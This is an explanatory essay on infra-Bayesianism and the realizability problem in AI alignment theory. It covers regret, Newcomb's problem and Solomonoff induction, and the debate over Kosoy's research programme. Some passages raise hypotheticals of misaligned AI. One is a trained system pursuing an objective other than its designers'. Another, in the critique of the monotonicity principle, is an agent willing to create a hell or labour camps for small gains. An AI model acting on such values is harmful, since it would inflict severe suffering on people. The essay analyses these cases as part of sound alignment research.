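# Infra-Bayesianism and the realizability problem: formalism and relevance

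## Learning agents, the realizability assumption and Newcomb's problem

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of how an agent should learn and make decisions when none of the hypotheses it can consider correctly describes its world. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel began developing it in 2020 as a contribution to AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. The theory modifies Bayesian reasoning, in which an agent assigns probabilities to hypotheses and updates those probabilities as evidence comes in. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis may specify some features of the world and leave the rest open, and the agent judges a plan by the worst outcome the hypothesis allows.

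Kosoy and Appel believe alignment needs something like infra-Bayesianism before it can have a sound theory. Critics doubt that the results justify the difficulty of the mathematics. The disagreement depends on a few ideas from reinforcement learning theory and on Newcomb's problem, an old puzzle about prediction.

### Agents, environments and regret

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that act, observe what follows and adjust. At each step the agent picks an action from a finite set A and receives an observation from a finite set O. An environment is a function e: (A×O)* × A → ΔO, where (A×O)* is the set of finite histories and ΔO is the set of probability distributions over observations. It takes the history so far and the latest action, and returns a probability for each possible observation. A policy is a rule that takes a history and returns an action, or probabilities over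 actions. Rewards depend on the history of actions and observations. Many of the sources instead have the agent minimise loss, which is reward with the sign flipped.

The agent does not know which environment it is in. It starts with a hypothesis class, the set of environments it can consider. A Bayesian agent also has a prior, which assigns probabilities to these environments before the agent sees any evidence.

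An agent plays a slot machine with two levers, where each pull pays a dollar or nothing. The agent knows that the right lever pays half the time. The left lever is either generous, paying 80% of the time, or stingy, paying 20%. The agent's hypothesis class contains these two possibilities, and its prior gives each a probability of 0.5. One winning pull on the left raises the probability of "generous" to 0.8, and a second raises it to about 0.94. This is a bandit problem, meaning that the odds depend only on the current pull and not on what the agent did earlier.

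Regret is how much worse a policy does than the best policy for the same environment. An agent that always pulls the left lever has no regret if that lever is generous. If the lever is stingy, the agent earns 20 cents a round on average where it could have earned 50, a regret of 30 cents a round. It would do better to test the left lever first and then settle on whichever lever looks best. Suppose it has 10,000 rounds and spends the first 100 on the test. With a stingy lever, the test costs $30, or 0.3 cents a round. With a million rounds and a test of 1,000 pulls, the cost is $300, or 0.03 cents a round, and the already small chance that the test misleads the agent is smaller still.

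A hypothesis class is learnable if some family of policies, one for each horizon, has regret that tends to zero on every member of the class as the horizon grows. The infra-Bayesian literature usually replaces the fixed number of rounds with an endless game and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a loss t steps ahead counts only γᵗ as much as a loss now. The total loss is then

L = (1 − γ)(ℓ₀ + γℓ₁ + γ²ℓ₂ + …),

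and the regret of a policy π in an environment e is

Regret(π, e) = E[L under π in e] − min over π* of E[L under π* in e].

Learnability requires this quantity to go to zero, for every e in the class, as γ approaches 1. Moving γ towards 1 lengthens the horizon, because the agent cares more about distant losses. If a countable class is learnable and a Bayesian agent's prior gives every member positive probability, then the policies that do best on average under that prior also learn the class.

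Some classes are not learnable. For example, the levers could be replaced with two buttons, one of which brings zero loss for ever and the other maximum loss for ever, with no way to tell them apart before pressing. An agent that presses the first button with probability p has an expected loss of p in one of the two possible environments and 1 − p in the other. At least one of these losses is a half or more, whatever p is, and a longer horizon does not help because the first press determines all later losses. An action with irreversible bad consequences, like pressing the wrong button, is called a trap. The real world has many traps, most obviously actions that lead to death. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), a survey of her research programme, Kosoy treats traps as a separate problem from the one that infra-Bayesianism addresses. Most regret guarantees, classical or infra-Bayesian,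 assume there are no traps.

### What rests on realizability

The slot-machine agent achieved all its results in an environment on its own list. Realizability is the assumption that the true environment is in the agent's hypothesis class. For a Bayesian with a countable class, this usually means that the prior gives the true environment some positive probability, however small. Such a prior is said to have a "grain of truth". An environment outside the class is non-realizable, and a prior that gives the true environment zero probability is misspecified.

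Much of standard theory needs the realizability assumption. For example, the merging-of-opinions theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, which Gelb (2025) discusses in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, guarantees that a Bayesian's predictions will come to match what happens, so long as the prior has a grain of truth. Even then, the guarantee covers only the policy the agent follows, so an agent that has settled on the right-hand lever may stay wrong about the left-hand one for ever. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026), which reports the first working infra-Bayesian agent, points out that the regret guarantees of Bayesian reinforcement learning also depend on realizability. Without it, according to the paper, a Bayesian agent can become confidently wrong and its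 regret can grow without bound. The fact about Bayes-optimal policies in the last section also fails without realizability, because it concerns only members of the class.

Misspecification is sometimes harmless. Gelb considers an agent that watches a sequence of coin flips and assumes that the coin has some fixed bias, every bias being equally likely. After k heads in n flips, the agent uses Laplace's formula and gives the next flip a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) of landing heads. If the flips alternate between heads and tails, the estimate converges to one half, which misses the pattern but is the best approximation the class contains. If the flips instead come in runs that double in length (one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on), the estimate swings forever between roughly one third and two thirds. After 15 flips the agent has seen 5 heads and gives heads a probability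 of 6/17, about 0.35, just before 16 heads in a row. After 31 flips it has seen 21 heads and gives heads 22/33, about 0.67, just before 32 tails. At the end of each run the agent favours the side that just came up by about two to one, and the entire next run lands on the other side.

The example shows only that the failure is possible, since a larger hypothesis class would include this particular pattern. The reason to expect the failure in practice is that the real world contains the agent itself and other things at least as complex as the agent, and no hypothesis simple enough for the agent to use can fully describe them.

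Other branches of learning theory can do without the realizability assumption. In classification and sequence prediction, some theorems guarantee that an algorithm will do nearly as well as the best hypothesis in its class, even when every hypothesis is false. When Appel and Kosoy wrote *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), they found few such results for reinforcement learning. For a Bayesian who only observes, the best result they could find required the environment to be ergodic, which roughly means that its long-run statistics are stable. By 2023 Kosoy could cite some results for reinforcement learning itself, though she still considered it much less understood than the other settings.

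### Newcomb's problem

Another limitation of the standard definition of an environment is that the agent's next observation depends on what it has done so far, not on what it is disposed to do. The definition therefore cannot describe a world in which somebody predicts the agent and acts on the prediction.

Newcomb's problem, named after the physicist William Newcomb and published by the philosopher Robert Nozick in 1969, is the classic example. A player faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A very reliable predictor has already predicted the choice, and put the million in the opaque box if and only if it expected the player to take only that box. The player knows all this. In the version Kosoy described in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, the predictor is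 a being called Omega, with a computer large enough to simulate the player.

Causal decision theory ranks actions by their effects, and the player's choice cannot affect the contents of a box that Omega filled earlier. If q is the player's probability that the million is there, the opaque box alone is worth q × $1,000,000. Both boxes together are worth $1,000 more whatever q is, so the causal theorist takes both.

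Evidential decision theory ranks actions by the payoff the player would expect on learning that they had taken them. Suppose Omega is right 99% of the time. A player who takes one box can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. A player who takes both can expect 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. With these payoffs, taking one box has the higher expected payoff whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

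An agent that follows updateless decision theory chooses a complete policy as if it had not yet observed anything, then follows that policy whatever it observes. Since Omega's prediction depends on the policy, the agent chooses a policy of taking one box and receives the million.

Kosoy assumes that one-boxing is correct and that a good theory should recommend it. Some philosophers disagree, and a defender of causal decision theory can reply that Omega has rigged the game to reward people who would take one box, but that once the boxes are filled, taking both is still better. If this reply is right, a theory that recommends one-boxing is wrong, however rigorous its mathematics.

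On AXRP, Kosoy called Newcomb's problem a special case of the realizability problem. If Omega can predict the agent, the agent cannot predict Omega, because it could then work out its own choice in advance and do the opposite. An environment that contains Omega therefore lies outside the agent's hypothesis class. This is a good reason to want one theory for both problems, but one can arise without the other. Aryal and colleagues describe 2021 work in which Bell and others let rewards and transitions depend on the agent's policy and found that a common type of learner may then never reach the best policy. That set-up does not require the environment to be too complex for the agent to describe. A theory might therefore handle predictors well and still offer little for a world that is merely too large, or the reverse.

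### Uncertainty without probabilities

In infra-Bayesianism, the agent does not assign probabilities to what it cannot describe. This is called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight. It is usually represented by a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The philosopher Isaac Levi called such a set a credal set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares it to a committee in which each member holds one precise opinion and the committee as a whole represents the agent's beliefs. In the technical definition, the set is closed and convex, so it includes every mixture of its members.

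Suppose an agent is sure only that a coin lands heads with a probability between 0.3 and 0.6. Someone offers an even bet of a dollar on either side. Betting on heads has an expected value between −40 and +20 cents, and betting on tails between −20 and +40 cents. An agent that goes by the worst case turns down both, since refusing guarantees zero. A Bayesian who spread belief evenly over the interval would treat the probability of heads as 0.45, bet on tails and expect to gain 10 cents. Whether that is sensible depends on whether the Bayesian had a good reason to spread belief evenly. Levi thought that agents often have no such reason. In a 1985 passage that appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, he argued that an agent may refuse to name a probability because it clearly judges that the evidence makes any exact figure arbitrary, not because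 its mind is unclear. But if the coin does land tails 55% of the time, the worst-case agent has passed up a good bet.

The tradition behind this is old. In a list of authors who represent degrees of belief by ranges, Mahtani goes back to John Maynard Keynes in 1921. nLab's *imprecise probability*, an entry in a collaborative mathematics wiki, credits credal sets to Levi's work of 1980 and their further development to the statistician Peter Walley in 1991. Walley's framework starts from the prices at which an agent is willing to buy a gamble, and lets the highest buying price fall short of the lowest selling price. In economics, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave the worst-case rule its best-known form, maximin expected utility, in 1989. The agent has a set C of probability distributions and chooses the action a for which

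min over P in C of E_P[utility of a]

is largest. The link to infra-Bayesianism is close. Kosoy notes in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that the theory's rule for updating on evidence is equivalent to one that Gilboa and Schmeidler had described, in different mathematical language.

Kosoy told AXRP that she had read little of this literature when the idea came to her, and that the main novelty was connecting imprecise probability to reinforcement learning. Each hypothesis becomes a set of distributions, and the agent has an ordinary prior over these sets. For example, one hypothesis about a stream of bits might be that every second bit is zero. It makes no prediction about the other bits, so the agent can learn and use the regular half even if the rest follows a pattern that no computer can generate. A hypothesis of this kind is called a law when it covers the agent's actions as well as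 its observations, and Murphy is the imagined adversary who picks the worst case that a law allows. The agent no longer needs a complete and correct description of its world, but some of the realizability assumption remains, because at least one of its partial descriptions has to be true.

### The programme and the dispute

Kosoy, a former software engineer who moved into alignment research, first set out her learning-theoretic agenda in 2018. Its aim is a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents that could be used to prove, under stated assumptions, that a given AI design is aligned. A forerunner of infra-Bayesianism, "Forecasting Using Incomplete Models", is dated 2017 in Kosoy's *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list*. Infra-Bayesianism itself appeared in August 2020, after five months of joint work, in a sequence of online posts by Kosoy and Appel, who publishes under the name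 Diffractor. By Appel's account, Kosoy originated almost all of the ideas and theorems, and Appel fleshed out the proofs and wrote everything up. Kosoy was then a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that had long worked on the foundations of agency. She and Appel later formed the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL). Seeking money to hire a third researcher, Kosoy wrote in *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents* that the group had spent about $400,000 over the previous year. The agenda also covers limits on computing power, traps, and agents whose values concern things they never observe, and Kosoy has complained that people confuse infra-Bayesianism with the whole agenda.

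The theory's supporters and critics disagree on three questions. The most basic is whether non-realizability matters for alignment, or whether it troubles idealised models far more than the systems people build. The second is whether infra-Bayesianism solves the problem if it does matter, which depends on how much the theorems guarantee and on whether the treatment of Newcomb's problem explains the right answer or builds it in. The third is whether the theory needs to be so difficult. Appel and Kosoy warned readers in 2020 that their posts required "loading a tower of novel concepts" into one's head, and they now send newcomers to Gelb's gentler sequence, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*. Supporters can regard the difficulty as inherent to the subject. Critics suspect that a good part of it is avoidable, and that it keeps other researchers from finding out whether the theory works.

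## The case that realizability must be given up

Kosoy, Appel and Gelb think realizability fails for any agent acting in the real world, however large its hypothesis class. If they are right, theorems that assume realizability describe toy models. They give two arguments, one about the computing power that hypotheses need and the other about an agent that tries to predict itself.

### Why the true world is never on the list

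An agent has to work out what each of its hypotheses predicts, so each must take less computation than the agent as a whole. An exact description of a world that contains the agent takes more, so it cannot be one of those hypotheses. Appel and Kosoy conclude that a generally intelligent agent is necessarily in the non-realizable setting.

Unlimited computing power would not close the gap. The standard model of a predictor with unlimited computing power is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. It considers every program that could be generating a sequence of bits and gives shorter programs more weight. No program can compute the resulting forecasts, so the predictor lies outside its own hypothesis class. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, describes how the gap reappears when the predictor and its hypotheses all gain access to an oracle,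 a device that answers questions no program can answer. The hypotheses become richer, and the best predictor over them again needs more than the oracle provides. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* notes that the "no free lunch" theorems of learning theory also prevent an agent from treating every environment as possible.

In an AXRP interview, Daniel Filan asked Kosoy why a Bayesian could not spread probability over all the distributions that share a known feature, such as every second bit being zero. Kosoy answered that the average of these distributions is a single distribution, which makes definite predictions about the other bits too. The agent can compute this average, so the agent is in effect certain that the whole world is simple enough to compute. Kosoy calls this a "dogmatic belief" and says it is false.

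The self-prediction argument holds however much computing power the agent has. Suppose the agent must go left or right, and one of its hypotheses includes an exact prediction of its choice, which it can read before it acts. If the agent always does the opposite of what it reads, no such hypothesis can be true.

This argument is narrower than the one about computation. In the classical set-up the agent's action is an input to the environment, so the agent doesn't need to predict it. The problem arises only when something in the environment depends on how the agent reasons, as Omega's prediction does. The argument also rules out only definite predictions. Kusum works with reflective oracles, which answer questions about the output of machines that can consult the same oracle. Where any definite answer would cause a contradiction, the oracle may answer at random. For the contrary agent, it gives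 each action a probability of one half, which is correct because an agent that does the opposite of a coin flip goes left half the time. With a reflective oracle, a predictor can therefore belong to its own hypothesis class. But no computer can implement such an oracle exactly, so for real agents the argument about computation is the main reason to give up realizability.

A commenter on Gelb's post questioned that argument too, asking whether an agent must be able to compute a hypothesis to learn that it is true. Suppose a hidden function takes a network of points and returns a number. Under one hypothesis, the number is the size of the largest group of points that are all linked to one another. Under the other, it is the size of the largest group with no links between its points. Nobody knows an efficient way to compute either number for large networks, but the learner can tell which hypothesis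 is true by submitting a network of n points with a link between every pair. The function returns n under the first hypothesis and 1 under the second.

The reply was that such cases are rare outside contrived examples. To escape non-realizability, designers would need a hypothesis class that they could write down, that an agent could feasibly learn, and that contained an exact description of the universe. This seems very unlikely, but that is now a judgement of plausibility rather than a proof that realizability is impossible.

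### Where alignment meets the problem

Gelb lists four kinds of situation in which non-realizability matters for alignment. The broadest is any AI that acts in the physical world, because the world is too complex for the AI to describe. A more specific case is an AI that counts itself as part of its environment. Classical theory assumes that the agent is outside the world and interacts with it through actions and observations, which Gelb calls Cartesian duality. But a real AI runs on hardware that outside forces, or the AI itself, can alter.

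Gelb's list also includes agents that modify themselves. Such an agent needs a model of itself, which cannot be perfect. This matters for whether an aligned system stays aligned as it changes. Training may produce a system that pursues a different objective from the one its designers trained it on, and an agent may build a more intelligent successor or a group of sub-agents. In the remaining situation, several agents model one another, as in Newcomb's problem.

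These cases overlap heavily, and an AI in the physical world may face all of them at once. The list is therefore better evidence of how widely non-realizability applies than of how much harm it does. Gelb uses a bet to show the harm. Omega has two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have the answer yes, and chooses which one to ask Bob, a Bayesian. Bob may bet on yes, bet on no or decline. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Bob assumes his bet does not affect the right answer, so he thinks he has at least an even chance of winning. He therefore expects to gain at least 5 cents, and bets.

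Omega, however, can predict both the answers and Bob's bets. Bob would get both questions right only a quarter of the time. In all other cases Omega can ask him one that he will get wrong, and his average result is

0.25 × $1.10 − 0.75 × $1 = −$0.475 a round.

An infra-Bayesian with Knightian uncertainty about how Omega chooses would decline, because for each bet there is some way Omega could choose that makes it lose money on average. Bob might also learn to decline if he noticed over many rounds that he loses three bets in four whichever way he bets. But to explain those losses, he would have to believe that his own bet influences the question or the answer. Gelb argues that a Bayesian must either accept this odd view of cause and effect or keep losing.

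### A policy that learns its whole class and still fails

An agent can do just as badly without an opponent. For example, an agent might have two actions, X and Y, where X always gives a loss of 0 and Y always gives a loss of 1. After each action it observes a 0 or a 1. Its hypothesis class contains only bandits. The agent plays Y as long as its observations follow the pattern 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and after the first departure it plays X forever.

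Take a bandit in which 0 and 1 are equally likely after Y. The pattern survives t observations with probability 1/2ᵗ. Always playing X would cost nothing, so the agent's regret is simply its expected loss from playing Y:

Regret = (1 − γ)(1 + γ/2 + γ²/4 + …) = (1 − γ)/(1 − γ/2).

This is about 0.02 when γ is 0.99 and about 0.002 when γ is 0.999. The result is nearly the same for other bandits. If 0 comes up with probability p after Y, the agent plays Y an average of (1 + p)/(1 − p + p²) times before the pattern breaks. This average is at most about 2.16, so the regret is at most 2.16 × (1 − γ). The regret goes to zero on every bandit as γ approaches 1, which means the policy learns the class.

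Now put the agent in a world where the observations alternate for ever. The pattern never breaks, the agent plays Y at every step, and its loss is

(1 − γ)(1 + γ + γ² + …) = 1

for every γ. No policy could do worse.

The guarantee permits this because regret is an average over histories, weighted by their probability in the environment. In any bandit, the probability of 20 perfectly alternating observations is less than one in a million. The agent's actions after such a history therefore barely affect its regret, so a bound on regret barely constrains those actions.

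Adding a little noise to the world would not prevent the agent's failure. A more tolerant policy could play Y until, at some point after the first 100 steps, more than a tenth of the observations have repeated the previous one. In a bandit, at least half of the observations repeat the previous one on average, so the agent soon switches to X and its regret still vanishes. But if the observations alternate with only rare exceptions, the agent may never switch.

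Enlarging the hypothesis class can remove the flaw for one sequence but leaves it for others. A machine with two hidden states can generate the alternating sequence, so an agent that learns the class of machines with finitely many hidden states cannot have the flaw for that sequence. It could still have the flaw for the sequence with a 1 at every position that is not divisible by a square larger than 1 (positions 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 10 and so on) and a 0 everywhere else. The rule is simple and a real process could follow it, but every machine in the larger class assigns a long stretch of the sequence a probability close to zero. The flaw would hardly matter if it depended on a random string, since the world would be very unlikely to produce that string. It is dangerous when it depends on a sequence that is natural in the real world but nearly impossible under every hypothesis the agent has.

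If a policy this bad can have low regret, then proving low regret is not enough to show that an agent is safe. The example looks contrived, because nobody would design such an agent on purpose and it is hard to see why training would produce one. Defenders can grant this and still want a theorem that covers every policy with low regret, because designers who rely on a proof of safety need it to cover whatever policy they end up with.

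One could also answer the complaint by considering only the Bayes-optimal policy, the one that does best on average under the agent's prior. This works in the special case where all the agent's hypotheses say that its actions have no effect on the observations, and at least one hypothesis gives every finite sequence nonzero probability. A Bayes-optimal agent then never plays Y, because replacing Y with X after any history would lower its expected loss.

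But most agents have to allow that their actions might matter. Suppose observing a 1 now adds 10 to the agent's loss, on top of the loss from its action, and the agent's prior includes hypotheses in which playing Y can lead to more 0s. In fact its actions have no effect on what it observes. The agent's observations form a message in Morse code with a promise of 1,000 steps of 0s if it plays Y until step 1,000. The agent complies, but the promised 0s don't follow. It then receives a new message with an apology and the same promise for step 10,000, and so on.

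Whether the agent keeps falling for this depends on its prior. Suppose the prior gives honest messages a fair probability, and makes a Morse message very unlikely on every other hypothesis. Each new message then leaves the agent at least half convinced that the promise is true. Roughly, at step t the agent pays 1 now for an even chance of saving 10 at about step 10t, which looks worthwhile as long as

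5γ^(9t) > 1.

For γ close to 1, this holds until t is about 0.18/(1 − γ). The agent's effective lifetime is roughly 1/(1 − γ), so the agent wastes about the first 18% of its lifetime on Y, however long that lifetime is. None of its hypotheses contains a trap, and it follows the best policy for its prior.

### What a Solomonoff predictor can learn

The prior in the Morse example is odd, however, because it favours messages that tell the truth over messages that mean the opposite of what they say. A more reasonable prior might not. The natural candidate is Solomonoff's prior, which favours short programs. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, asked how Solomonoff induction handles a sequence that is only partly regular. In their main example, each even bit copies the odd bit before it, while the odd bits are arbitrary. If no computer could generate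 the odd bits, the true sequence is outside the predictor's class. They remark that any child would soon spot the rule, but experts had failed for six years to settle whether Solomonoff induction would.

Lattimore and colleagues proved that the probability the predictor gives to the correct even bit tends to 1. The same holds for any computable rule, including the rule that every even bit is 0. Roughly, the proof compares the programs that obey the rule at a given position with those that break it there. Because the rule is computable, one can cut off the output of each rule-breaking program at its first violation, which turns it into a program for a finite string that must also encode where the string stops. As the sequence grows, the total weight of these programs becomes negligible compared with the weight of all the programs whose output begins with the same bits. Programs that wrongly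 predict an exception at the next even bit therefore cannot mislead the predictor forever.

The theorem applies to Solomonoff's normalised predictor. Some programs halt or run on without producing more output, so the raw probabilities of 0 and 1 add up to less than 1, and normalising rescales them to add up to 1. Lattimore and colleagues showed that without this rescaling, the probability of the correct even bit can fail to converge to 1. Their proof for the normalised version relied on an unpublished result that they knew only from private communication.

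Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, report that they found no public version of that result, but their own bounds imply the same convergence by a different route. For a rule whose program is k bits long, the squared errors on the bits the rule fixes have a finite sum, and the bound on that sum grows roughly as 2²ᵏ. For a 50-bit rule the bound is about 10³⁰, so this does not guarantee learning in any realistic time. Bauwens and Kuznetsov do not know whether a much better bound is possible for rules in general. They did find one that grows only as a power of k for rules that sort inputs into two classes within a fixed time limit. The known guarantees for partial regularities are far weaker than those for a sequence generated entirely by a k-bit program, where the errors themselves add up to at most about 0.7k plus a constant.

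Lattimore and colleagues left open what happens when the rule is noisy, for example whether the forecast settles at 80% if each even bit is 0 with a probability of 80%. The question is still open for the ordinary Solomonoff predictor, but Kusum, in a fellowship project, proved that the forecast does settle there for a predictor with a reflective oracle. The proof constructs a hypothesis that uses the noisy rule on the even bits and copies the predictor's own forecasts on the odd ones. With a reflective oracle, this hypothesis belongs to the predictor's class, which limits how much it can outperform the predictor. The two agree on the odd bits, so any difference in performance comes from the even ones. The predictor's total squared error on the even bits therefore has a finite expected value, and Kusum's bound on that value grows in proportion to the length of the rule's description.

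The theorem also covers rules that only give a range for a probability. These rules are a simple case of what Kosoy called incomplete models before infra-Bayesianism. So a predictor with an ordinary prior over complete hypotheses can learn some of the partial descriptions that infra-Bayesianism uses as hypotheses.

These results count against the claim that a dogmatic belief in a computable world must mislead a Bayesian. The Solomonoff predictor learns the even bits even though it is wrongly certain that some program generates the whole sequence. But no computer can run this predictor, and the bandit example shows that an agent with a smaller hypothesis class can learn that class perfectly and still fail. The predictor also takes no actions, so it never faces a choice like the one in the Morse example, where the agent gave up something now for a large saving later. The theorems do not settle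 whether an agent that plans with Solomonoff's prior would learn to avoid Y.

Defenders can also argue that showing an ideal learner notices a zero in every second place should not require a hard theorem. People learn that a hot stove burns without understanding everything else in the kitchen. In infra-Bayesianism, the pattern of zeros can itself be a hypothesis, although this alone does not rule out every bad policy.

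### From ideal agents to alignment protocols

Kosoy argued on AXRP that alignment needs an answer to non-realizability. She wants to understand what it means for a learning system to operate in a world outside its hypothesis class. In her view, a proof of alignment that assumed realizability would cover only worlds simpler than the AI. She also finds it unrealistic to assume stable long-run statistics instead, because a physical system reaches them at thermal equilibrium, and everything interesting happens before then.

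Kosoy's programme begins with ideal agents. The first step is to work out what an agent with only partial knowledge of its world should do, leaving aside how anyone would build it. Petillo, who interviewed Kosoy about the programme, gives a reason for starting with such abstract work. Anyone can discuss what it means for a system to have goals or to understand something, but these questions are intractable when stated so loosely.

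The next stage is to find algorithms that provably come close to the ideal. Some of the later work Kosoy has posted belongs to this stage. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, with Appel as first author, concerns agents whose models assign a convex set of probability distributions to each decision. Another paper introduces "ambiguous online learning", in which a learner may offer several labels for an item and can count as correct if one of them is right.

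The final stage is an alignment protocol, a design for how an AI should learn its user's values and act on them. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy describes a candidate called Physicalist Superimitation, previously PreDCA, which is meant to make that learning reliable. She presents it as a hypothesis. The protocol rests on infra-Bayesian physicalism, an extension of the theory to agents that are part of the physical world.

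The protocol needs this extension because, as Kosoy pointed out on AXRP, human values may not be expressible in terms of what a person observes and does. For example, someone may care about a relative's welfare, and not only about receiving good news of it. An AI that serves such values has to reason about a physical world that contains both the user and itself, and realizability fails in that setting. Kosoy therefore wants to address the problem at the level of ideal agents, though critics doubt that the later stages will ever reach the systems that companies build.

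## The case that the theory follows what can be formalised

Kosoy's programme starts with ideal agents partly because people can prove theorems about them. Some critics suspect that this has determined which questions its researchers study, and that the answers will be of little use for understanding real AI systems. Others accept the questions but would use different tools to answer them.

### How tools can choose problems

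David Matolcsi, who trained in pure mathematics, spent three months studying infra-Bayesianism during a fellowship under Kosoy and wrote up his doubts in February 2023. He had applied because it was the alignment programme closest to his own field. He met other mathematicians who had become convinced that alignment mattered, then turned to infra-Bayesianism because it was the most mathematical proposal on offer. Looking back, he thought this was a poor way to choose a research topic, and compared himself to a man who owns only a hammer and is desperate to find nails. He did not think this criticism applied to Kosoy, who he believed would switch to programming or philosophy if she thought either was a better route to alignment.

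Matolcsi's worry is about formalizability bias, the tendency to favour questions because they allow precise statements and proofs, whether or not they matter most. Sincere researchers can develop this bias too. People choose work they are good at, and researchers first answer the questions that yield theorems, which then suggest more questions of the same sort. Colleagues also recognise a theorem as an achievement more easily than a slightly clearer view of a vague problem. After some years the field may have a great deal of correct mathematics that is only loosely connected to the question it started from.

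Matolcsi's observation shows that the number of mathematicians who join the programme is poor evidence that its problem matters, since many would have joined the most mathematical programme in any case. But their reasons for joining don't show whether the programme is right, because a problem that a mathematician chooses because it suits her may still be important.

Evidence of bias in the theory itself has to come from the research. Biased researchers would tend to keep unrealistic assumptions, because dropping them makes proofs harder. They would neglect important problems that resisted proof and apply their favourite tools to new problems without asking whether the tools fit.

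Kosoy has a good answer to the objection that her assumptions are unrealistic. She gave it in her comments on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* (2021) by Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who studies brain-like AI. She makes as many simplifying assumptions as she needs, as long as some of the core difficulty remains, and relaxes them once she has a solution. Her example is a series of designs for an AI that can hand decisions to a human user. The earliest design works only if the user's most likely action is always the best one. The next, delegative reinforcement learning, needs a user who sometimes takes the best action and never falls into a trap. A later design assumes still less.

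This work also counts against the charge of neglect. Matolcsi considers traps the most serious flaw in AIXI, the standard model of an ideal agent, which chooses its actions using Solomonoff's prior. He points out that infra-Bayesianism does not address them. But Kosoy had already proved a regret bound for delegative reinforcement learning that allows for traps, although the bound relies on the user to avoid them.

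Kosoy said in AXRP's episode 14 (2022) that she and Appel devised the theory to solve non-realizability, so the problem came before the theory. However, she described non-realizability as a problem in the theoretical analysis of learning algorithms, which is a gap in what theorists can prove. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* calls non-realizability the most realistic setting, which is hard to dispute, but a gap in the theorems need not cause many failures in practice.

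### A principle nobody wanted

The charge about carrying tools over to new problems is stronger against infra-Bayesian physicalism, the extension that Kosoy's alignment protocol rests on. Physicalism is partly meant to improve on Solomonoff's version of Occam's razor. Solomonoff's prior favours short programs that generate the agent's own observations. Such a program must specify where the agent is in the universe as well as the laws of physics, so the true hypothesis is very long even if the laws are short. Physicalism instead describes the universe from the outside.

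Matolcsi found this question more interesting than most others in the programme. But he noted that Kosoy was already thinking in infra-Bayesian terms when she took it up, and he saw no strong reason why a good account of Occam's razor should need them. He advised newcomers to attempt the problem themselves before studying her solution.

The choice of framework had a drawback. In infra-Bayesian physicalism, an agent's values concern which computations the universe runs, and the mathematics requires that no computation have negative value, a condition called the monotonicity principle. Torture then has a value of zero at worst and an ice cream has a positive value, so the agent would agree to create a hell in return for an ice cream. Matolcsi reports that Kosoy regarded this as a serious problem. The best reply he had heard from her was that the universe is probably finite, so a hell would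 take up room that the agent could use for something good. He answered that such an agent would still put humanity in labour camps if that slightly sped up its expansion into space. He concluded that the principle was too deep in the framework to remove, and that the framework had failed.

Here the formalism did shape the theory's content, because the monotonicity principle came with mathematics that people had chosen for other reasons. Nobody adopted the principle because it seemed true. Yet supporters did not simply accept it. *Infra-Bayesianism*, an index of posts on the forum LessWrong, lists an April 2025 post by Marcus Ogren called "Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism". Matolcsi quotes Kosoy as saying that working out the mathematics usually brings more understanding than philosophical argument, at least while the mathematical understanding is still shallow. The episode gives her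 view some support, since the same assumption might have gone unnoticed for much longer in a vaguer theory.

### Napoleon and the chess players

Matolcsi doubts that knowledge of ideal agents will help anyone much in understanding the first dangerous AI. This is his main objection, and it would stand even if everyone had chosen the theory for good reasons.

He begins with the case for the other side, using chess as an example. Nobody can predict the moves of Garry Kasparov or of the program AlphaZero by inspecting their neurons. But both roughly approximate minimax, a procedure that considers every possible continuation and picks the move with the best worst case. No computer could run minimax on a whole game of chess, but it is simple enough to reason about. For example, one can prove that a minimax player will not fall for scholar's mate, a beginner's trick that wins in four moves, so it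 is reasonable to expect that Kasparov and AlphaZero won't either. We might learn about a powerful AI in the same way, by proving theorems about an ideal agent.

Matolcsi accepts this in principle, but asks how close AI systems will be to the ideal by the time they can threaten humanity. He imagines the first such system as about as capable as Napoleon and the nuclear physicist Edward Teller combined, with an immense capacity to copy itself. Napoleon pursued his goals fairly consistently and sometimes changed his mind when he saw new evidence, so in a weak sense he approximated a Bayesian. He may have been a little closer to an infra-Bayesian, because people do prepare for the worst. But understanding the difference better would not have helped the British generals predict his movements, or his schoolteacher raise him as a peaceful citizen. Matolcsi expects the first transformative AI to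 be a patchwork of heuristics, like humans but more alien.

The chess example works partly because everyone knows what a chess player wants, and partly because a search of a few moves reveals the blunder. Minimax is much less useful for predicting how strong players choose among reasonable moves. If five moves all lead to a draw with best play, minimax rates them equally, so we can't use it to predict which one Kasparov will pick. Napoleon's teacher faced an even harder problem, because he would have needed to know what the boy would come to want. He could not have worked that out from a theory of how to pursue given goals, however closely Napoleon followed it.

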